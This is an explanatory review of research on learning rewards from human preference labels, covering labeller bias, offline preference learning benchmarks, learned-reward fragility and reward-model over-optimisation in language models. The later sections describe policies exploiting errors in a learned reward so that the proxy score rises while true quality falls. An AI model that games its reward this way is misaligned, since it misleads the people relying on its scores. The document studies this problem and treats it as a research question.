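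### A crash before the questions

The team then used videos from a driving simulator to test whether beliefs about an agent change people's labels. One group first watched a car obey traffic laws, avoid obstacles and overtake safely. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash. A control group saw neither video.

Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, the car followed the same route for the same time, but it drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. In one pair, for example, the car overtook a slow driver in one clip and stayed behind in the other.

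The researchers recruited 259 people and kept the 146 who passed two attention checks, which required them to reject, with extreme confidence, both crashing and running a red light. They then removed a few people at random to leave 46 in each group. They analysed only the answers given with extreme confidence, and averaged these for each person.

People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe video did (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta was 0.31, which means that in a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious one than the person who saw the safe video. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

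These labellers were not taught a reward and were told only that their preferences would help to improve a self-driving car. Seeing the crash may therefore have changed how much they cared about safety, as well as what they believed about the car. Dandekar and colleagues checked beliefs separately by asking which skills the car still needed to learn and having GPT-4 rate the answers. Those who had seen the crash described a less safe car. This shows that beliefs changed, but not that the change in beliefs caused the change in labels. Teaching both groups the same dollar values for a minute saved and for a crash would have separated the two explanations better.

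The video may also have affected people's confidence, and the team kept only the most confident answers. If the crash made people surer of their cautious answers and less sure of their bold ones, the average would shift even if every choice stayed the same. The team didn't train a car on the human labels, so the study can't show whether making the labellers' beliefs more accurate would have improved its driving.

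Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about the agent's known limits and showing them clips of its current behaviour between rounds of labelling. They say the clips should be representative, since hiding failures would manipulate the labels. But current behaviour can be a poor guide to what the agent will be able to do after training, as with the robot on the ledge.

### Choosing an answer as a lesson

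The instructions in the driving study deliberately presented people's answers as a way to train the car. Knowing this can change people's choices even if they have no particular beliefs about the car.

Treiman, Ho and Kool showed this with the ultimatum game in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023). One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Participants responded to offers of $1 to $6. Some knew that their responses would train an AI, and a webcam icon reminded them in every round.

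In the first experiment, which recruited 217 people, those who were training an AI rejected offers of $3 or less more often than those who weren't. The same effect appeared in a second experiment, with 339 recruits, even when only other people would face the trained AI. Participants sacrificed little by rejecting these offers, because the bonus was 5 per cent of the earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost at most 15 cents.

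The change in behaviour can also outlast the training. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) report that people who had trained an AI kept rejecting more offers in a later session, even after learning that their responses would no longer be used to train it.

It isn't clear that people were planning ahead. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), the same team had some participants train an AI that would later respond to proposals, including their own. Accepting low offers would have earned them money immediately, and again later when they made low offers to the AI. They still rejected unfair offers, which suggests that they followed intuition. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) similarly cautions that people may not be considering future consequences at all. Asking for consent could also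 distort the data. *Opting In?* (2026) points out that telling people about AI training may change their behaviour, and that those who agree to it may differ from those who don't.

The ultimatum game is only loosely similar to comparing clips, because its players give up their own money, but it raises a doubt about studies that teach labellers the reward. A labeller who knows what every event is worth may still choose the clip that seems to set a better example, even if the other clip has the higher partial return or the lower regret.

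### Keeping goals and beliefs apart

When a labeller prefers the inland road because they distrust the car, their label reflects both their goal and their belief about the car. As in the treasure example, the learner can separate the two by using Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return (the partial return plus the labeller's estimate of what will follow). If the car later becomes more skilful, it can use the same reward to choose the cliff road.

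Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated labellers and a robot on a 5-by-5 grid. Both labellers wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. One knew the walls were solid. The other believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so thought every corner was close to the goal.

The learner recovered the same reward from both, but needed about 15,000 labels to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is eight times as many as the delivery study collected, for a world a quarter of the size. Learning was slower when the labellers' estimates of the future influenced their choices more. It was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same cell, because the two estimates then cancelled out.

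The researchers also worked out what happens when the learner assumes the wrong preference model. The table shows whether unlimited labels lead to a reward that matches the labeller's goals. For labellers who judge by regret, the researchers assume that the learner knows how the environment works.

| People judge by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
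|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The safest assumption in this table is that people judge by bootstrapped return, but it doesn't help if they actually judge by regret and misunderstand the environment. The simulated labellers followed the bootstrapped-return model exactly, so the experiment provides no evidence that people do.

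If people judge by bootstrapped return and the learner assumes partial return, the learned reward depends on which pairs people see. Suppose a robot can turn left for a reward of 0 or right for a reward of 0.5. In one pair, the left turn ends in a state with an estimated future return of 1, and the right turn ends in a state with an estimated future return of −1. The totals are 1 and −0.5, so people choose the left turn. If the dataset contains enough pairs like this one, the learner will give the left turn the higher reward.

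### Searching for a revealing question

The method in *CRED*, which varies the environment as well as the robot's routes, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the distance a delivery robot travels on grass or asphalt. It chooses each question in four steps, starting from its current probability distribution over the weights:

1. Draw many sets of weights from the distribution and keep the ones that differ most from one another.
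2. For each set, plan the route that would be best if those weights were correct.
3. For every pair of routes, calculate how much a person's answer would reduce the uncertainty about the weights on average.
4. Repeat this in other environments, for example with different road surfaces, and ask about the most informative pair found.

Changing the environment matters because some maps can't reveal certain preferences. If every route is paved, no answer will show whether the person minds grass more than asphalt.

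The team tested the method on two tasks with 25 people. In the tabletop task, a robot arm had to carry coffee without passing over electronics. In the navigation task, a delivery robot had to avoid crossing asphalt roads, and participants also learned that grass might be less energy-efficient. Each person answered six questions per task with each of three methods. The table shows the median correlation between the learned reward and the true one.

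| How the method chose its questions | Navigation | Tabletop |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Random routes in random environments | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Variations on the best route under the current average estimate | 0.38 | 0.51 |

All of CRED's advantages were statistically significant except the one over random routes in the tabletop task. The researchers suggest that a few outliers in that task came from people who didn't follow the instructions.

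Tests with synthetic labels can miss how hard a question is for people to answer. In simulated navigation, random routes in random environments were competitive with CRED. When people gave the labels, random routes did clearly worse than CRED, and participants found them harder to compare (a median of 4.5 out of 7 for ease, against 6 for CRED). Two meandering routes might be hard for a person to compare, though not for a program. The simulated and human results aren't exactly comparable, because the simulated labellers also answered more questions.

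### What a correlation of 0.78 leaves out

To calculate the correlation, the researchers made a grid of feature combinations, such as a long route with a little grass and a lot of asphalt. They scored each combination once with the true weights and once with the learned weights, then measured how closely the two sets of scores rose and fell together. A correlation of 1 means the learned reward is correct apart from its scale and an added constant.

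This makes the measure quick to compute, since nobody has to train a policy. But a few large weights can dominate it. For navigation, the true weights were −5 for asphalt, −2 for grass, −1 for path length and −0.1 each for paved surfaces and concrete, before the researchers scaled them. Suppose the learned reward penalises asphalt and ignores everything else. If all the features vary independently over the same range, its correlation with the true reward is

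5 / √(5² + 2² + 1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.91.

That is well above CRED's median of 0.78, but a robot with this reward would cross any amount of grass and take any detour to avoid asphalt.

A robot can also behave perfectly when the correlation is similar. After two labels, the fruit-picking learner had weights of 1 for an apple and 0.12 for a pear, while the true weights were 1.5 and 1. On the same assumptions, the correlation is 0.89, but the robot still picks all the fruit. The correlation should therefore be reported with a second measure, such as the true return of the robot's routes. The CRED team ran the learned rewards on real robots but reported no such measure.

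The true reward was also less certain than its exact weights suggest. The instructions described what to avoid, and the researchers chose weights to match. A labeller could follow the instructions faithfully and still dislike grass more or less than those weights imply. A correlation below 1 may therefore reflect a difference of opinion between labellers and researchers as well as a failure to learn.

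### Letting people choose the pairs

A robot that chooses its own questions doesn't know the answers in advance, which limits how fast it can learn. Suppose 16 reward functions are still possible. The best question the robot can ask will rule out half of them, so finding the right one takes four questions. Someone who already knows the right one can look for a question that rules out 12 at once.

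Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, therefore had people build the pairs themselves. This works well only if the teacher knows what the robot has already learned. If several people in a household teach the same robot to set the table, one of them may spend an evening teaching it where the mug goes without knowing that someone else already has.

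Their solution has the robot show the teacher two arrangements before each teaching round and mark the one it already ranks higher. They compared two ways of choosing this *understanding statement*. A "mean" statement summarises the robot's average estimate of the reward. A "ToM-2" statement, named after second-order theory of mind, is the one that should best correct the teacher's outdated beliefs about what the robot knows.

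In simulations, the number of rounds needed for a good estimate grew in proportion to the number of reward features. A robot that chose its own questions needed about 1.6 rounds per feature, compared with about 0.8 for perfectly informed teachers. Four teachers who took turns without knowing what the others had taught needed about 1.1. ToM-2 statements reduced the four teachers' figure to about 0.95, while mean statements gave no advantage with 20 or more features.

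The human study had 101 participants, who taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. They took turns with a program that taught the robot out of their sight and always had access to what the robot had learned. Participants saw a picture of the correct arrangement, which gave them the best outcome but not the whole reward, since it couldn't show how much a misplaced fork matters compared with a misplaced cup.

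The main measure, *alignment*, compares the direction of the robot's weights with the direction of the true ones. It averages the scores of all the weights that the robot still considers possible, because a single best estimate can look right by luck. For example, suppose there are two features and the possible weights are spread evenly over a half-circle centred on the true direction. Their average points in the true direction and would score 1, even though the robot has ruled out only half of the possibilities. Averaging the individual scores gives 0.64.

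ToM-2 statements led to better final alignment than no statements (effect size 0.30) or mean statements (0.24). Both effects are small. If the differences between conditions follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.30 means that about 62 per cent of people would do better with ToM-2 statements than with none.

Final alignment also includes what the robot learned from the program, which taught half the rounds. To isolate people's contribution, Mirenzi and Admoni measured how much each participant's rounds reduced the true reward the robot would lose by acting on its estimates. By this measure, ToM-2 statements still beat no statements (0.24), but their advantage over mean statements nearly disappeared (0.07, p = 0.48). Some of the gain in alignment may therefore have come from the program's rounds, or from better estimates of weights that barely affected where the robot put the cutlery.

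Participants also completed two sets of rounds in which the robot chose the questions, but the paper doesn't analyse those rounds. The evidence that the robot learns to set the table faster when a teacher chooses the questions than when it chooses its own therefore comes only from simulated teachers, who always pick the most informative pair they can find.

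## Fixed datasets: learning when no further questions can be asked

A robot that learns by trial and error can break things, and the people who labelled its clips may no longer be available when a researcher wants to try a better algorithm. *Offline preference learning* is meant for these situations. The learner receives only a fixed set of labelled pairs, usually along with a larger set of unlabelled recordings. It can't ask about a case it is unsure of or try out a movement to see what happens. The Pong agents whose labels all came early, by contrast, could still keep playing the game.

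### Two stages

Most methods first fit a reward to the labelled pairs, using summed rewards and the logistic rule. They then score every step of the unlabelled recordings with this reward and train a policy on the result by *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns only from recorded actions. Many offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they treat anything missing from the recordings as if it would turn out badly.

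Researchers usually test these methods on D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour that comes with a true reward for each task. Scores are usually scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The simulated robots include a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". The recordings vary in quality. "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" recordings come from that policy's whole training history, and "medium-expert" recordings are half medium and half expert.

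Labels are much scarcer than recorded steps. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) uses 100 to 500 labelled pairs per dataset, while a single dataset can hold a million steps. With so few labels, the learned reward can be badly wrong. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* compared learned and true rewards in two walker tasks and found that the learned values bunched together in the middle of the range. Policies based on the learned rewards earned much less than policies based on the true reward.

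Before using any labels, the team's method learns two things from the unlabelled recordings: a set of numerical features that describe where each action tends to lead, and a policy that takes a list of weights on those features as input. The labels then only have to determine the weights, typically a few hundred numbers. This is much like the fruit-picking example, except that an algorithm chooses what to count. The features don't always suit the task, so the method also adjusts them to fit the labels.

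### Crowd labels for the D4RL tasks

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, collected human labels for some of these tasks and questioned the way that most methods interpret them. People remember striking moments, so a fall may count for more than a hundred ordinary steps. What happened earlier in a clip can also change how people see the rest. The model therefore replaces summed reward with a weighted sum:

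P(A preferred to B) = logistic(Σ wₜ rₜ over A − Σ wₜ rₜ over B).

The reward rₜ depends on everything in the clip up to step t, and the weight wₜ depends on the whole clip. The weights in each clip add up to 1. If a fall in a 100-step clip has a weight of 0.5 and the other steps share the rest equally, the fall counts 99 times as much as any other step.

The table shows average scores for policies trained on the true reward and on three rewards learned from the same human labels. All four used the same offline algorithm, IQL.

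| Tasks | True reward | Learned, each step judged alone | Learned, with memory of earlier steps | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.3 |
| Hopper and walker | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm (success rate, %) | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

These were strong results in 2023, but in some cases the scores varied widely between runs. On one hopper dataset, the simplest learner averaged 11.6 over eight runs, with a standard deviation of 30.3.

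The method also drops the weights when it trains the policy, so the policy receives only rₜ. If the learner represented people's dislike of falls mainly through a large weight, the policy's penalty for falling may be too small.

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected crowd labels on a larger scale, covering 30 tasks and about 15 million steps of behaviour, and filtered them twice to remove unreliable answers. They wanted to replace the scripted labellers of earlier benchmarks, partly because Kim, Park and colleagues had found that human and synthetic labels often disagreed. Yuan and colleagues report that policies trained on their crowd labels were competitive with those trained on handwritten rewards.

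Researchers still use both human and synthetic labels. *PrefMoE* (2026) uses crowd labels for its running-robot and maze tasks, and includes a rival method designed to filter out bad labels. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses synthetic labels for its D4RL and robot-arm datasets, except for one set of hopper recordings with human labels.

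### Labels that no method predicted well

Yuan and colleagues' crowd labels can be hard to predict, despite the good results they report. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* tested five ways of learning a reward from 68 labels, of which 8 came at the start and 60 one at a time. In the main experiments, a program chose between segments by the logistic rule and got 5 to 15 per cent of the labels wrong. When the researchers switched to the crowd labels from Uni-RLHF, none of the five methods predicted unseen labels well, and choosing informative questions no longer did better than choosing at random.

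The researchers think this is because the crowd's members wanted different things, which a single reward function can't represent. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. Answers would also be hard to predict if people were careless or didn't judge clips by summed reward. With noisy labels, 68 may be too few. Repeating the test with many labels from one person would help separate these explanations.

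Even with synthetic labels, policies trained on the five methods' rewards performed about equally well, although the methods differed clearly in how well they predicted the labels. The researchers note that this often happens in preference learning. A simpler reason on some offline tasks is that the reward hardly affects the policy.

### Good scores without a reward

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replaced every reward in the D4RL recordings with either zero or the average reward of the whole dataset. Neither replacement shows which actions are good. They then trained policies as usual and scored them by the true reward. The table shows raw returns, averaged over three runs.

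| Dataset | True reward | Average reward at every step | Zero at every step | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 | 2.5% |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 | 0% |
| Hopper, expert | 572 | 617 | 428 | 18 | 0% |

The last column measures how much the true reward helped:

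degradation = (true − best alternative) / (true − worst alternative),

where the alternatives are the three columns to the right of the true reward, and negative results count as zero. For the maze, this is (134.6 − 44.8) / (134.6 − 30.5) = 86.3 per cent. For the hopper datasets it is zero, because a constant reward did slightly better than the true one.

When all rewards are zero, the algorithm in this table imitates the recordings, which works if they show good behaviour. Imitation fails in the maze, where the recorded robot travels between random locations and only the reward indicates which location is right.

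Shin and colleagues therefore ran their main tests on five tasks with a degradation of at least 20 per cent. On the other tasks, a good score is weak evidence that the learned reward is good. For example, on the half-cheetah's medium recordings, a constant reward, which needs no labels, reached 97 per cent of the true-reward score. Rewards learned from randomly chosen pairs reached 102 per cent, and those learned from carefully chosen pairs reached 103 per cent.

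The maze is a much better test. In a pilot study with six people, the best version of the method scored 122.6 in the maze, closing 87 per cent of the gap between a random policy and one trained on the true reward. The participants also taught a simulated robot to circle an open area anticlockwise. No recording contained a complete circle, so the algorithm joined pieces of different recordings. This version of offline learning is less strict, since people could still answer questions about the recordings.

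### The survival instinct

Imitation can't explain every good score. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that policies trained on wrong rewards could do far better than the recorded behaviour. They tried zeros, random numbers and the true reward with its sign reversed. The table shows D4RL scores for ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm.

| Dataset | Recordings | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
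|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the first dataset, a hopper rewarded for doing the opposite of its task scored higher than one trained on the true reward. Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism in the algorithm combined with a bias in the data.

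The bias arises because an episode stops when the hopper falls, so the longest recordings show the best hopping. The pessimism makes the algorithm avoid situations that the recordings don't cover, including the time after a fall. For example, suppose the reversed reward is −3 per step of hopping, and the algorithm assumes −6 per step outside the recordings. Hopping for 1,000 steps then gives −3,000, while falling after 300 steps gives 300 × (−3) + 700 × (−6) = −5,100. The robot therefore does best by staying upright, and hopping forwards is the only way of staying upright that the recordings show.

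Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves as if it were constrained to stay within the recorded situations. Within that constraint, it maximises whatever reward it has, even if that reward is wrong. If every way of staying within the recorded situations is good, the reward makes little difference.

The other two datasets in the table lack this advantage. The medium-replay recordings show many ways for the hopper to stay upright, some poor, so the robot needs the reward to choose between them. Half-cheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so their length does not indicate how good the behaviour is.

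The researchers helped the wrong-reward policies by removing the recorded falls from the hopper and walker data before training. Training on the true reward without the falls raises its score on the first dataset from 84.8 to 88.1, which is still below the scores of all three wrong rewards. The researchers also used the true score to choose the best of up to four algorithm settings for each dataset and reward, so the true reward was not completely hidden.

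These results can show which crowd-labelled datasets really test a learned reward. Li and colleagues trained policies with IQL on the same four hopper and walker datasets as Kim, Park and colleagues.

| Dataset | Each step judged alone (Kim, Park and colleagues) | Preference Transformer | True reward (Li and colleagues) | Zero reward (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 11.6 | 84.5 | 61.0 | 16.5 |
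| Hopper, medium-expert | 57.8 | 69.0 | 109.2 | 52.8 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 72.1 | 71.3 | 57.7 | 15.5 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 108.3 | 110.1 | 111.0 | 106.2 |

The two teams used different versions of IQL, so small gaps between their columns mean little. On the last dataset, a policy trained with every reward set to zero scores almost as well as any other. The scores of about 100 to 110 there, including the one for contrastive preference learning, are therefore very weak evidence of a good learned reward, and the medium-replay datasets are better tests.

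Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as well as the true one, to show how much of a score comes from the data. The subspace study did this by setting every reward to zero, which led to clearly worse policies than the true reward on most of its tasks.

### Rewards that can't train a second policy

Pessimistic training keeps the policy close to the recordings, which can hide errors in the learned reward. Those errors may appear when someone uses the same reward to train a new policy that is free to explore. Ibarz and colleagues saw this in Atari games when they froze a learned reward and trained a new policy from scratch.

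McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, looked for the causes in simpler tasks with synthetic labels. They trained a half-cheetah robot while learning its reward, then froze the reward and trained a new half-cheetah on it. They varied how long the first robot trained, from one million to eight million steps, but kept the number of labels the same.

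When the first robot practised more between rounds of labelling, it did better but the second robot did worse. The first robot soon supplied mostly clips of good running, and in one of the datasets with the most practice, nearly all the segments had high true rewards. The researchers hypothesise that the labels therefore provided little information about how to get from flailing to running, which the second robot still needed because it was a beginner. The effect did not appear in their small grid worlds.

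One of those grid worlds shows a different cause. It has two rooms, and the robot gets a reward for staying in the inner one. The first policy spends nearly all its time there, so few labels cover the outer room, and a neural network may assign high rewards to parts of it by accident. With a single network, some new policies did much better than the first policy, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

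When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Averaging helps because the networks tend to make different mistakes. If the inner room is worth 1, and one network wrongly assigns 3 to an outer cell while the other four assign it 0, the average for that cell is only 0.6.

The first policy performed about equally well with one network or five, so its score didn't reveal the problem. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward can't train a second policy has learned a policy rather than a reward. That may be good enough if nobody needs the reward again, but it isn't if a developer later wants to use the reward with a stronger algorithm.

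### A small error and the worst policy

Low error on the dataset does not reveal the problem either. Suppose a robot makes one move per episode and can take the road, cross the grass or drive into a pond.

| Move | Share of recorded moves | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Grass | 39% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pond | 1% | 0 | 1.1 |

The learned reward is exactly right for 99 per cent of the recorded moves, with an average error of 0.01 × 1.1 = 0.011, but the best policy under this reward is to drive into the pond every time.

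The mistake would be hard to detect from the labels. Of 500 pairs of moves drawn at random, only about ten compare the pond with something else. If the labels follow the logistic rule, using the learned reward instead of the true one raises the expected loss by only about 0.003 per pair.

Fluri and colleagues proved the general result that low training error does not guarantee low regret. The regret of a policy is the return it gives up compared with an optimal policy. The main idea takes only a few lines to show for episodes of fixed length. Two conditions are enough:

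1. Some policy has high regret.
2. The states and actions that this policy visits make up less than a small share ε of the data.

Raising the true reward to its maximum everywhere the bad policy visits introduces an average error of less than ε times the true reward's range. The bad policy is optimal under this altered reward because it earns the maximum at every step. Large environments usually contain many bad policies that the data barely cover.

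Regret can be bounded if the data cover every action in every state. Suppose each state-action pair makes up at least a share p of the data, and the learned reward's average error on the data is e. Then no single reward can be wrong by more than e/p. Over an episode of T steps, the best policy under the learned reward has a regret of at most 2Te/p. The factor of 2 arises because the learner may both overrate a bad policy and underrate the best one.

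In the pond example, T is 1 and p is 0.01, so keeping the regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.0005. For a robot with millions of possible positions, p is so small that the guarantee is useless. This problem differs from identifiability because the labels may contain enough information in principle, and a learner with a small remaining error can still find a terrible policy.

Pessimism can help here too. An offline algorithm that distrusts rarely recorded actions may avoid the pond despite its high learned reward.

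### Comparing the two rewards directly

An experimenter who knows the true reward can also compare it with the learned one without training a policy. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* reports the correlation between the two over all the recorded steps, alongside the policy's score. This comparison assumes that the labellers wanted what the true reward measures. The team justifies this by noting that the hopper's labellers were told to value speed and stability, which also raise its true reward.

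A plain correlation can be too strict, because potential shaping can lower it without affecting the best policy. *EPIC*, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, removes the shaping first. It replaces each reward r(s, a, s′), for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, with

C(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′)],

where γ is the discount factor, E denotes an average, and S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. The extra terms cancel the bonuses that shaping adds and subtracts. If ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards, then

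EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping, positive scaling or an added constant. It is 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

In the pond example, the correlation over the recorded moves is 0.91, so the distance is a fairly small 0.22, even though the learned reward leads to the worst possible policy. If the three moves count equally, the correlation drops to −0.16 and the distance rises to 0.76. The distance therefore depends heavily on which steps the experimenter includes and how often. The random draws can also combine states in ways that never occur, so the distance may reflect rewards for impossible moves. Because EPIC ignores constants, it also can't detect the kind of shift that makes a robot delay the end of its task.

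The *trajectory alignment coefficient* compares rankings instead. Someone ranks a set of trajectories, the learned reward ranks the same set by return, and the coefficient measures how well the rankings match. Without ties, it is

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs,

which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. It doesn't require a true reward, since a person can supply the first ranking. If the trajectories differ in length, it can also detect a harmful constant.

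The fruit-picking robot shows its main weakness. Under the true reward, an apple is worth 1.5 and a pear 1, but the robot learned weights of 1 for apples and 0.12 for pears.

| Fruit picked | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|
| Two apples | 3 | 2 |
| An apple and a pear | 2.5 | 1.12 |
| Two pears | 2 | 0.24 |
| One apple | 1.5 | 1 |

Five of the six pairs are in the same order, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. The exception is two pears against one apple, the choice the robot gets wrong when it runs short of time. If the test set leaves out the trajectory with two pears, the coefficient is 1.

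## Language models with a stand-in for the true reward

The true reward in the delivery game fits in a table of six rows. Nobody can write such a table for a chatbot's answers, because how good an answer is depends on the question and on the person asking it. *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's textbook, describes preferences as what people use when there is no right answer, as when choosing the better of two poems.

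People also want different things from the same answer. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated users' tastes from about 115,000 votes on Arena, a website where people question two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Accuracy, as scored by another language model, mattered most, but users differed widely in how much they cared about it and in their taste for length and tables. The team then simulated choosing from ten models' answers the one that best suited each user and question. They predict that users would prefer this answer to the best single model's 65 per cent of the time, even though the chosen models had lower benchmark scores on average (63 against 70).

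An experimenter could still teach labellers a points system for accuracy, tone and length. The results would show how well people apply those points, but other people would have set the points differently. Some researchers therefore treat a large reward model's scores as the true reward. Others ask language models questions with checkable answers and compare the correctness of the answers with human approval.

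### A large reward model as the truth

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) started the first approach in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to know how far a developer can optimise a learned reward before the results get worse. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements this required, so they used the output of an existing 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the *gold* model, as the true reward.

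A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the team always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one. This produced 100,000 labels, and the team kept a tenth of them for testing. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the labels alone. They then optimised a language model's answers against the score from one of these smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

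They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the learned reward picks one. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. To put both on one scale, the team measured the distance from the starting model by the *KL divergence*,

KL = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over answers y from the optimised policy π,

where π₀ is the starting policy. It is zero if nothing has changed, and grows as the optimised policy favours answers that the starting policy rarely gave. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n.

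With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gain in true reward:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the learned reward. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The table shows an invented case with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gain in true reward |
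|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The learned reward of the chosen answer rises all the way down the table, because adding more answers to choose from can't lower the maximum. A developer who sees only the learned reward would think that choosing from 60,000 answers is better than choosing from 148. This is *over-optimisation*, the same problem as in the Atari games where the predicted reward rose while the score collapsed.

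Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different shapes, but they tested the best-of-n formula on further data. They chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger reward models led to higher true rewards, and α and β changed smoothly with model size. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that number, more labels helped, but training on the same labels four times did not. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because its true reward was higher at the start, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance.

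Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the true reward at any given distance from the starting model, though the team warns that this may depend on the training settings.

Simple noise in the learned reward can't explain the fall in the true reward. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any gain in the learned reward then comes from the true reward and half from noise, so the true reward rises more slowly than the learned reward but never falls. The learned rewards must therefore have contained another kind of error, such as scoring some answers far too high, as happened with the pond in the driving example.

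### Why more labels help so slowly

Methods that skip the separate reward model also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the stand-in for the true reward. Collecting new labels during training helps, as it did in Atari. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but the gains shrink each time.

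Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one by treating the task as a selection problem. They assumed the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m random answers is then roughly σ√(2 log m) better than average, so each doubling of m adds less than the one before.

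Two things limit how many answers the optimised policy can choose from. If it may move only a KL distance K from the starting model, it can in effect pick the best of about e^K answers. And M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the labels provide no information about the rest. Aouad and colleagues prove that

gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, the labels limit the gain to 3.8σ with 600 labels and 5.2σ with 300,000. Five hundred times as many labels therefore raise the ceiling by little more than a third. The formula also gives a rule for when to stop: moving much further than log(pM) from the starting model can't bring a larger gain, but it does risk over-optimisation.

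They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and learners of 0.6 to 4 billion. The gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and they measured the highest true reward that best-of-n reached with each learned reward. For the smallest learner, growth with the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, against 57.1 per cent for growth in proportion to M. Plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the results show that gains grow very slowly but don't establish the exact formula. For the two larger learners, statistical tests on noiseless labels favoured the square root of log M.

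The pattern also held when the labels followed the logistic rule, which reversed about a third of them. But the team found each peak by looking at the true reward, which a developer can't do. They leave testing with human labels to future work.

### What the gold model can't get wrong

A gold model always gives the same comparison the same label. If researchers add logistic noise to its labels, the errors cancel out with enough data. Human errors are often biased in one direction, and collecting more labels doesn't correct that bias.

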